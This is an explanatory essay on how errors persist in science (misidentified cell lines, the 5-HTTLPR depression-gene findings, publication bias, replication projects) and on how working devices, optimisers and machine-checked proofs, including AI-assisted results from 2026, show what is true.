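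Repeating an experiment in several cell lines does not always expose a false result. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification*, from 2009, describes tests of six widely used lines that supposedly came from adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer. Three were HeLa, one was a bladder cancer, one came from a mouse and one from a rat. A scientist who found the same effect in the three HeLa lines could have mistaken it for three independent confirmations, though all three lines came from the same woman.

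Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, describe a team that did something similar. The team had seen an effect in a prostate cancer line called ALVA-31, and repeated the work in a line called PC-3 to make sure the effect was not limited to one type of cell. Other scientists had already shown that ALVA-31 and PC-3 are the same line.

To measure the whole problem, Horbach and Halffman took an international register of misidentified cell lines and selected 451 with no known genuine stock. They searched for papers that named one of these lines or cited the article that introduced it, and found 32,755, which other papers had cited about 500,000 times. Up to a tenth of the 32,755 may have been included by mistake. But the search left out lines with ambiguous names and lines that still exist in genuine form, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, it is less than 1% of all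 papers on cells.

Many of the 32,755 papers may have sound conclusions, because some experiments need only human cells of any type. This also helps the error last. Such experiments can succeed with mislabelled cells, so their success is no evidence that the label is right, and the scientists have no reason to suspect it is wrong.

Publishing a cell line's true origin often did little to correct later papers. In 2001 researchers reported that JCA-1, a supposed prostate cancer line, came from a bladder cancer. Horbach and Halffman found 18 later papers on the line, and only three showed any awareness of this. A family of supposed thymus cells was really liver cancer, but 13 of the 15 most recent papers on these cells still described them as thymus cells, without mentioning the mistake.

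### Analyses that can hardly fail

The serotonin transporter is a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and many antidepressants block it. People inherit a long or a short version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that helps control the transporter's gene. Researchers reasonably suspected that this variant affected depression and began testing the idea in the 1990s, but their results were inconsistent.

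In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation for the inconsistency, reporting that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. By July 2018 other papers had cited theirs more than 8,000 times. In Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander reports that about 450 studies looked at the variant. One analysis pooled 15 studies and found that the variant affected how patients responded to antidepressants. Another concluded that testing patients for it before prescribing would be worth the cost.

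Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, then tested the idea in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, mostly from a British health database and an international consortium. They chose the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten refereed papers on depression, and registered their main analysis in advance. They found no clear evidence that 5-HTTLPR affected depression, either directly or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes.

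The earlier studies had been far too small. A review of 103 studies of genes and environment from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. Reliably detecting the strongest single variant in the largest depression study before Border's would take about 34,100 people. Yet 65% of the 103 studies had reported positive results.

False results can survive partly because a team can choose among several measures of depression, kinds of stress and statistical methods. Border and colleagues ran 32 tests of each variant in combination with stress or poverty. The best result for 5-HTTLPR had a p-value of 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Nine of the 16 variants had at least one result below 0.05, so a team that ran all the tests and reported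 only the best for each variant could have announced nine discoveries. None of these results met the stricter threshold of 0.0031 that Border and colleagues had set to allow for testing 16 variants.

If the 32 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give p < 0.05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The real tests overlapped, so the chance was lower, but still far above 5%.

The review of studies from 2000 to 2009 also found that 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones were. A team that failed to confirm the original link could look for a link with a different kind of stress and present it as new. Failed replications had larger samples than successful ones, the reverse of what we would expect if the effects were real.

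Many of these studies also did not adjust properly for ancestry. If people of one ancestry carry a variant more often and also suffer more depression for unrelated reasons, any study that mixes them with people of other ancestries may find the same false link between the variant and depression.

Combining the studies did not solve the problem. A 2014 review, *The Genetics of Major Depression*, lists five pooled analyses of 5-HTTLPR's direct effect, three of which were significant. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot recover unpublished failures or remove a bias that all the studies share.

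Defenders of the older findings replied that large studies measure depression and stress crudely. Border and colleagues tested this objection by simulating data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reported traumas. Even then, a sample the size of theirs would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for a typical small study to find. Their real data also showed the strong, known effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 66%. A less serious limitation is that the British data came only from people of European ancestry.

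### When a field rarely sees negative results

Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how unpublished failures affect a whole field. In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly with various experiments. If the claim is false, each test has a probability α of wrongly supporting it. If it is true, each test has a probability β of wrongly contradicting it. Every positive result is published, but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones are.

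Readers update their confidence by Bayes's rule after each paper, as if they were seeing every result. Once confidence passes a high threshold, such as 99.9%, the field treats the claim as fact and stops testing it. If confidence falls below a low threshold, such as 0.1%, the field abandons the claim.

Suppose studies have a false positive rate (α) of 0.05 and a false negative rate (β) of 0.4. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.05, or 12, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. If the claim is false and scientists test it 1,000 times, they get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish every positive result but only one in ten negative results, readers see 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones.

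Almost two-thirds of the published papers are therefore negative, and correct. But one positive paper raises readers' odds that the claim is true by more than two negative papers lower them. On average, 1.9 negative papers are published for each positive one, and together these papers multiply the odds by 12 × 0.42^1.9, or about 2.3. So readers become more confident in the false claim as the field works on it. If every result were published, readers would see 19 negative papers for each positive one and would soon drop the claim.

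With these error rates and strict thresholds, Nissen and colleagues found that a field will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. The negative antidepressant trials were published as negative only about an eighth as often as the positive trials were published as positive. Demanding more evidence does not help when publication bias is severe, because each new paper raises confidence in the false claim on average. True claims are almost always accepted in the model.

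Flexible analysis can make false claims harder to correct by raising the false-positive rate above what readers assume. If readers assume a rate of 5% but the real rate is 25%, the model's formulas imply, with β = 0.2, that about 59% of negative results must be published to stop confidence in a false claim from rising on average. If the real rate were 5%, about 9% would be enough.

Real readers are less naive than the readers in the model. They hear gossip about failures, as the fly researchers did, and may distrust a run of perfect results. But the model also leaves out flaws that several studies share, and such flaws would make a false claim harder to expose.

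Nissen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. As a claim becomes famous, negative results about it become more newsworthy and so should be easier to publish. When they added this to the model, the field accepted far fewer false claims. They give the example of a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that links an animal's symmetry to its success in finding mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, but a growing share of later ones found none.

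### What the replication projects found

Teams have also replicated many published findings at once, without waiting for problems to appear when others used them. *Pandora's Box*, a short column, compares three early projects. In psychology, 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 39% of the replications. The replication rate was 61% for 18 economics experiments and 62% for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

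The largest project so far is SCORE, funded by the US military research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, with a new result that was statistically significant and in the same direction. In another 10%, the new result was significant but in the opposite direction. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the new tests.

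This does not mean that 51% of the papers were wrong. Twelve other ways of judging success gave success rates between 29% and 75%. The replications were nearly certain to detect effects as large as the original ones, but many real effects may be smaller. With the median sample of 545, a study has about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications were therefore probably testing real effects that were smaller than reported, though the published size would still mislead anyone who relied on it. A successful replication is not conclusive either, because, as Tyner and colleagues note, it can repeat the original study's flaws.

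Another part of SCORE measured how much results depend on the choice of analysis. For each of 100 papers, at least five researchers independently analysed the original data to answer the original question. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 34% of the new analyses produced nearly the same effect as the original. Analysts reached the same conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Authors who report one reasonable analysis can therefore mislead readers without being dishonest, especially if a different choice would have made the paper harder to publish.

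SCORE included only papers published in journals, so it cannot show whether refereed papers are more reliable than unrefereed ones. But findings published in well-known journals had only about an even chance of replicating on the usual criterion. Replication rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but the differences between fields were no larger than chance could explain.

People who examined the individual claims made better predictions. Two groups of forecasters, one using structured discussion and the other a betting market, predicted the outcomes correctly 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. Three automated systems did not predict them consistently. The human forecasters only had to judge whether a finding would hold up, while referees also have to consider novelty, importance and presentation. With little extra effort, editors could ask referees to make the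 same judgment and publish the answers.

### What happens to citations after a failure

In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations to 80 studies from the three early replication projects. Times Higher Education reported that papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and that the gap remained after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that referees and editors may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

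Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding is weaker than the headlines implied. For *Nature* and *Science*, they compared eight papers with 13, so one very popular paper could greatly affect the average. Carol Ting made a more basic objection in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published in the blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). Serra-Garcia and Gneezy seemed to treat every replication without a significant result as proof that the original finding was false, which the organisers of the psychology project had warned against.

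Other researchers found no difference in citations. The modelling paper *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict whether a finding replicates. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis in which papers that failed to replicate spread "as quickly as replicating papers". The safest conclusion is that citations are a poor guide to whether a finding is sound.

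Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% after the failure was published, and that the decline grew over time. Most citations continued, though some may have been critical.

### How long correction took

Scientists eventually corrected the claims about depression genes with larger and stricter studies, as defenders of the present system can point out, but the correction took a long time. Caspi's paper appeared in 2003. By 2011 the review of earlier studies had shown that replications rarely succeeded. In 2018 a collaboration with 38,802 participants and a plan fixed in advance failed to find Caspi's effect, and Border's team published its results in 2019, 16 years after Caspi's paper. By then, researchers had spent money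 and time on hundreds of studies of an effect that probably never existed. They were still assessing similar claims in 2026, when the review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* warned that large effects from single variants are unlikely.

Referees had passed the original papers, and many of the scientists who built on them reported success, so neither group corrected the error. Practical use might not have exposed it either. If doctors had chosen antidepressants by testing for 5-HTTLPR, some patients would have recovered and others would not, as happens anyway, and no doctor could have seen that the test was worthless. The error came to light only when researchers set out to test the claim itself with very large samples. The belief about muscle disease lasted in a similar way. By 2007, evidence against it had been in print for about 12 years, and other authors had mostly ignored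 that evidence without anyone refuting it.

Misidentified cells have lasted longer still. Weiskirchen (2026), in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, recounts that Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa had taken over 18 other lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40. Colleagues responded with disbelief and resentment, and in 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism. Yet 57% of the papers that Horbach and Halffman counted date from 2000 or later. Weiskirchen's summary puts the cost of research spoiled by faulty cells at $28 billion a year in the United States, but that estimate covers all preclinical research that others cannot reproduce, and faulty cells account for only part of it.

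A genetic test can now identify a cell line in half a day for less than €40, but many scientists use it only when someone insists. *Cell line authentication* describes a journal that asked for proof of identity before sending papers to referees. Over three years, the journal considered 747 manuscripts that used human cells, and about 65% arrived without valid documents. The checks found 216 misidentified lines among 4,138. More than half of these were already listed in a public database as misidentified, with no genuine stock, so the authors could have looked them up before they started.

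## What machines, programs and proofs show by working

Researchers went on reporting links between 5-HTTLPR and depression for 16 years, partly because they had nothing that would visibly fail if the link did not exist. If a pump moves no water, its buyer finds out on the first day, and choosing a different statistical method won't change the result.

### Why a failed device is hard to defend

Users can test a claim that something works more easily than any other kind of claim. When another team tries a new method on a small network, it can see within a few hours whether the errors fall to a useful level. The team wants to use the network, so it is unlikely to overlook a failure.

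One trial is also strong evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose a method that works produces a good network nine times in ten, and a method that doesn't work produces one by luck once in a hundred. If the team first gave the method a 50% chance of working, a success raises that probability to 99%, and a failure lowers it to 9%.

When other people try to use a result and fail, the researchers who published it often blame them. A biologist can fairly answer that a protein behaves the same way whether or not another laboratory has the skill to observe it. That defence is weaker for a method. If competent engineers follow the published instructions and still can't train a network, the method doesn't work for them, whoever made the mistake, and they will go back to the old one. The researchers can win them back only by improving the instructions or the program until other people succeed.

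In 1985 the roboticist Rodney Brooks submitted a paper on controlling a mobile robot with layers of simple behaviours. Both referees advised against publication, he writes on his blog, but the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. Brooks says the design led directly to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that has sold more than 30 million units. Those sales are evidence that the design works, because buyers would have returned a vacuum cleaner that could not find its way round a room.

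Brooks picked his own example, and he admits that most researchers who think the rest of their field is wrong are wrong themselves. He was also arguing, in more philosophical papers from the same period, that intelligence does not need an internal model of the world. A referee dismissed one of these papers as having no scientific content. Sales of thirty million Roombas show that the control system was good enough for cleaning carpets, but not that Brooks was right about intelligence.

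### What a success leaves open

Suppose the second team gets a good network after 8,200 steps. It now knows that the method works, at least on this network and this data. But it has learned almost nothing about the paper's other three claims: the 20% saving, the explanation about noise and the promise that training never collapses.

A method can work even if the paper's explanation of why it works is wrong. The graph of errors would look the same whether the method worked by reducing noise, by taking larger steps or through something the paper barely mentioned, such as a slow start in the first few hundred steps. To find out, someone has to remove one ingredient at a time, which researchers call an ablation, but users seldom do this because they already have their network.

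People who use a method without knowing why it works may regret it when conditions change. If the method saves steps by reducing noise, it should save fewer when the program calculates each step from a larger sample, which has less noise to remove. If larger steps are the real cause, the saving might not change. A team about to spend ten times as much on computing would like to know which to expect. In *How not to complain about peer review*, the computer scientist Marcus says that building a system many people use is a real achievement, but that a paper about it should give readers insights or principles they can build on.

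### A wing, an optimiser and a layer

In 1937 the inventor David Davis offered the manufacturer Consolidated Aircraft a new wing profile, the shape of a wing's cross-section from front to back. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, tells the story in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Davis had drawn the profile with his own equations, which had little to do with accepted aerodynamics. Consolidated paid for tests in the wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, where the model did so well that the staff suspected their equipment and ran the tests again. The company put the wing on its B-24 bomber, and American factories built more than 18,000 B-24s in the Second World War.

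The wing worked, but not for any reason in Davis's equations. Its profile probably happened to keep the air next to the wing flowing in smooth layers for longer than usual, which reduces friction. Much of this benefit probably disappeared on service aircraft because of their rivets, dents and dirt.

The B-24 also had an unusually long, narrow wing. Its span was about 11.6 times its average width, against 7.6 for the B-17, the other main American heavy bomber. Part of a wing's drag comes from producing lift, and that part is inversely proportional to this ratio. Whatever its profile, the B-24's wing would have had about a third less of this drag than a B-17 wing of the same area producing the same lift at the same speed. The crews knew the bomber had a long range, but they could not tell how much of it came from Davis's profile.

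The Adam optimiser more closely resembles the invented training method. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented it at ICLR in 2015. For each number in a network, the program calculates a gradient, which measures how steeply the errors rise as that number increases, and then adjusts the number to reduce the errors. Adam divides each adjustment by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients, so that numbers with steep gradients do not change too much at once. The paper also contained a proof that Adam would do nearly as well as the best fixed answer on convex problems, which are simpler than neural networks because every valley leads to the same lowest level.

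Referees accepted the Adam paper at ICLR, but its proof was wrong. In a 2018 ICLR paper, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar pointed out that the proof assumed Adam's effective step size never grows, when in fact it can. They also constructed simple problems on which Adam moves away from the optimum.

A version of their example needs only one number and a repeating cycle of three gradients: 3, −1 and −1. These add up to 1, so the number should go down. Plain gradient descent moves it down by 3 and then up by 1 twice, a net move down of 1 per cycle. Adam with a very short memory, giving 90% of the weight to the latest squared gradient, behaves differently. Once the cycle settles, it shrinks the move of 3 to about 1.05 and the two moves of 1 to about 0.76 and 0.97, so the number rises by about 0.68 in every cycle, away from the answer.

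Practitioners use a much longer memory, and in this example that is enough to move Adam in the right direction. Reddi and his co-authors showed that for any fixed setting there is a problem on which Adam fails. But in 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that for any given problem in a broad class, a long enough memory brings Adam near a point where the errors level off. Practitioners had been using long enough memories for years without knowing that the length mattered in this way. Few adopted the repaired version that Reddi's team proposed, because it rarely gave better networks.

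Brooks's experience as an editor may help explain how the faulty proof passed. At the computer vision journal he co-founded in 1987, papers full of equations were much more likely to be accepted than papers with experiments. Referees often had little to say about the equations, and he suspected that many had not fully read them, but they would criticize any processed image in detail. This is one editor's memory of one journal, but it fits the finding by Bianchi and colleagues that more than half of the errors they identified in published AI papers were in the mathematics.

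In 2025 ICLR gave Adam's paper its Test of Time award. AdamW, a variant, remained a standard choice for training large models in 2025 and 2026, although some developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had moved much of their training to a newer method, Muon. Researchers still disagree about why Adam beats plain gradient descent on language models. One proposed explanation was occasional extreme noise in the gradients. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested it in 2023 by increasing the amount of data used for each training step until it included the whole dataset, which removes the sampling noise. Adam kept its advantage.

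Adam was published with a wrong proof, and batch normalisation with a wrong or at least badly incomplete explanation of why it works. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, of Google, introduced batch normalisation in 2015. A neural network passes its data through a series of layers. The method rescales the inputs to a layer so that they have a standard average and spread within each batch of examples, then lets the network learn whatever scale works best. With it, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image-recognition network in 14 times fewer training steps. They reasoned that each layer normally has to keep adjusting because its inputs change whenever the layers before it change. They thought the method worked by reducing this effect, which they called internal covariate shift.

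In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry deliberately reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after the normalisation. The noise's average and spread changed at every step, so each layer's inputs varied more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained almost as well as one with normal batch normalisation, and much better than one without it. The team proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the network's error change more smoothly as its weights change, so a training step that is expected to reduce the error is more likely to do so.

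Other researchers have put more emphasis on the method's effect on step sizes, and no explanation is generally accepted. Engineers adopted the method anyway. Batch normalisation was still common in image networks in 2026, while language models mostly use related methods that treat each example separately. The original paper, too, received a Test of Time award, from the ICML conference in 2025.

All three inventions spread because they worked, and in each case people corrected the explanation of why it worked by testing that explanation directly. Thousands of networks trained successfully with batch normalization, but this didn't show whether reducing internal covariate shift was the reason, because almost none of them depended on that explanation being right.

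### Hacking's electrons and Laudan's list

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much of a theory we should believe when things that rely on it work. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking recalls a friend describing an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

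Hacking argued that physicists believe in electrons mainly because they build machines that rely on particular things electrons do, and use those machines to investigate something else. The good predictions of electron theory are not their main reason. The machines would fail if nothing had those properties, so this is dependent use with a low chance of success if the claim is false. Hacking concluded only that someone who sprays electrons is justified in believing that they exist and have the properties the machine relies on. The full theory of the electron may still be wrong, and physicists who use incompatible models of electrons can share a machine that sprays them.

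Larry Laudan had attacked the wider inference two years earlier, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Many philosophers held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day but described things we now think don't exist, such as phlogiston, a substance supposedly given off by burning things; the ether, a medium supposed to carry light; and caloric, a fluid supposed to be heat.

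In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on how much work an engine can get from heat. He thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that falls from hot to cold without loss, like water over a mill wheel. Heat is not a fluid, and an engine uses some of it up, but engineers still rely on Carnot's central finding that no engine can beat a limit that depends only on the temperatures it works between.

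The list also includes weaker examples, such as the ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, which had a poor record of curing people. Defenders of realism have also replied that a theory's success supports the parts that produced it. The philosopher John Worrall observed in 1989 that when physicists gave up the ether, they kept the equations that Augustin Fresnel had derived for light with the ether in mind. On this view, Carnot's success supports his reasoning about temperature and cycles, but not his assumption that heat is a fluid, which did not contribute to that success. The weakness of this reply is that it is much easier to identify which parts of a theory produced its success once we know which parts survived.

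Hacking and Laudan would give the second team similar advice. If training speeds up whenever the team switches on the new method, the team may believe that the method does something, but this success doesn't justify believing the explanation about noise. The two philosophers disagree about what people may say they are manipulating. Eighteenth-century chemists thought they could move phlogiston from one substance to another at will. A description of what someone sprays, moves or switches on contains some theory, and the manipulation can succeed even when that theory is false.

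Manipulation can also test an explanation. Santurkar's team tested whether batch normalisation helps training mainly by reducing covariate shift. The shift was real, since the team could increase it at will, but increasing it barely changed training. Reducing it therefore could not be the main reason that batch normalisation helped. Successful use supports an explanation when the user does something that only that explanation gives a reason to do.

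### Three proofs from 2026

In mathematics a reader can sometimes check the whole result without trusting anybody. A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never squashes anything flat. The conjecture was that every such map can be undone, so that no two inputs give the same output.

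In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm in a moment. Anyone can check the rest by hand. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), *u* = −1/2, so the first number of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions and above. It remains open in two.

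A mathematical counterexample can be checked directly, much as a pump can be tested by running it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed one with the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day the counterexample was announced. Checking it was so much easier than finding it that a referee's opinion would add almost nothing.

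The counterexample is certain, but the sum does not show why the map works. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the formula "a massive miracle" in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A typical map of that size has 360 coefficients, 120 in each of its three formulas, and they would have to satisfy 1,329 equations, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find the map. Tao then reconstructs it from a simple fact. A cubic expression that is the product of three linear factors can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, depending on which factor is taken out. Multiplying the parts together therefore sends three different inputs to one output. Tao is not yet fully satisfied with his explanation of why one step of the reconstruction works.

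Nobody can check the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by plugging in numbers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs. Its construction generalised Erdős's square grid by replacing whole numbers with richer number systems.

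*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For the guaranteed number of pairs to reach twice the number of points, *n*, *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. No one will draw such a set and count the pairs, so the only way to check the claim is to follow the argument.

Nine mathematicians signed those remarks, but their signatures do not amount to nine independent checks. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant theory. The group's work on the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. Will Sawin saw that one prime number could replace the many that the model had used, and the group wrote out a shorter and more general argument. Rebuilding the proof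 in this way required understanding why each step was there, so the group would probably have got stuck at a false one. Ordinary refereeing seldom includes this kind of dependent use.

The third result would have been much harder to read. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Since 1969 mathematicians have found ways to use fewer, and by 2024 they had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2. In 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) sets out the argument and what the computer check covers, but leaves the final verdict to specialists.

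The proof has two halves, which people can check in quite different ways. One half shows that a method can multiply matrices with an exponent of 9/4, though the method would not speed up any real computer. OpenAI published the proof on October 2, and within weeks Rafael Pass had found an independent proof and other mathematicians had extended OpenAI's. Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

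The other half, a 111-page paper from November 24, shows that no method can do better. No amount of use could establish this, because it is a claim that something does not exist. For fifty years nobody had found a method that reached 2, which could have meant that 2 was impossible or that nobody had been clever enough. The proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, people could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a proven minimum. The argument is long and new and depends on other new papers, so OpenAI supplied a version that a computer can check.

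### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small central program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, back to a few axioms. It checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step in the Adam paper.

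How much reading a proof checker saves depends on how long the proof is compared with its statement. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Reading them at one line a second, day and night, would take five months. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and a reader can compare that with its formal version in a few minutes. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalise the theorem, said that the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

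The kernel checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement is the one its authors had in mind. Someone could formally prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist and so none of them is an exception. An author who made a similar slip in a long definition might not notice that the theorem applied to nothing.

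For the matrix result, OpenAI put the statement in a short file that a specialist can read. A tool called Comparator is designed to check that the long proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Maier read the file and found one difference from the paper. The paper's main theorem covers methods that divide as well as add, subtract and multiply, while the formal version leaves out division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change it over infinite number systems. But a person had to notice the gap and know the 1973 result.

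A formal proof may also assume earlier results without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance disproof that takes 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems, whose statements the team compared by hand with the original sources. A separate formal proof, more than twice as long, assumes the same two, so the agreement between the proofs is no evidence for the older theorems. Number theorists have relied on those theorems for decades, which is good evidence of the kind that Constant's engineers have for their equations.

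A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when the definitions are harder. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that the company's model had also written up in Lean. One was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980 about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The conjecture holds that two different groups can't produce the same algebra if they meet two technical conditions. The day after the release, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas argued that one of OpenAI's two groups fails both conditions. 梦晨 (Mengchen), reporting for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, writes that Nielsen had worked through all 37,000 lines of Lean.

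Nielsen suggested three possible problems, none of them a bad step accepted by Lean: the code might define one of the conditions wrongly, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's written description. If the third is right, the counterexample stands and OpenAI only has to correct the description. Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compiled. Unless Lean is inconsistent, two proofs that both compile can't contradict each other, so OpenAI's proof and Nielsen's must concern different objects or start from different assumptions. Mathematicians have to read the definitions to find out which.

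Such mistakes are common when nobody checks carefully. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited 161 programming problems that researchers use to test whether AI can write provably correct code, each with a formal statement of what the program should do. They found that 80 of the statements were arguably wrong, although all 161 had been accepted into the test set. These were routine exercises, and a famous conjecture gets far more attention. Still, a wrong statement is easy to approve, and it makes the proof look better than it is.

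Proofs that nobody has formalised can still contain unnoticed errors. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had a Lean version, after a sign error was found. OpenAI describes its whole collection as raw research data and warns that the unformalised results may contain mistakes.

Mathematicians must also judge why a theorem matters, and the nine who wrote about unit distances did this as good referees would. Thomas Bloom asked whether the disproof had taught anyone something new about geometry, and gave "a moderated yes". The disproof shows that deep number theory bears on such problems, but it lacks the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, though he had not checked the details. If Lean takes over checking the steps, referees will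 have more time for questions like Bloom's.

### Proofs about software

Proving theorems about programs is useful because a failure can be both rare and expensive. The usual way to look for crashes is fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program millions of random or deliberately odd inputs. This finds many bugs but can never show that none are left. A 64-megabyte file has about 500 million bits, and no one can try all the combinations, but a proof can cover them all at once.

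Such proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The team turned each of 239 existing fuzz tests into a theorem that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, then verified the proofs.

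The theorems hold for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time. They cover the parts of each library that the fuzz test reaches. They don't show that the output is correct, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy a no-crash theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells this service, but the audit of programming problems supports their conclusion.

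Using a program can then test what its proof leaves out. A team of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and a proof that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that never made a file smaller, though lean-zip's other proofs cover more. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how Claude was set to attack the program without being told about the proofs. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code.

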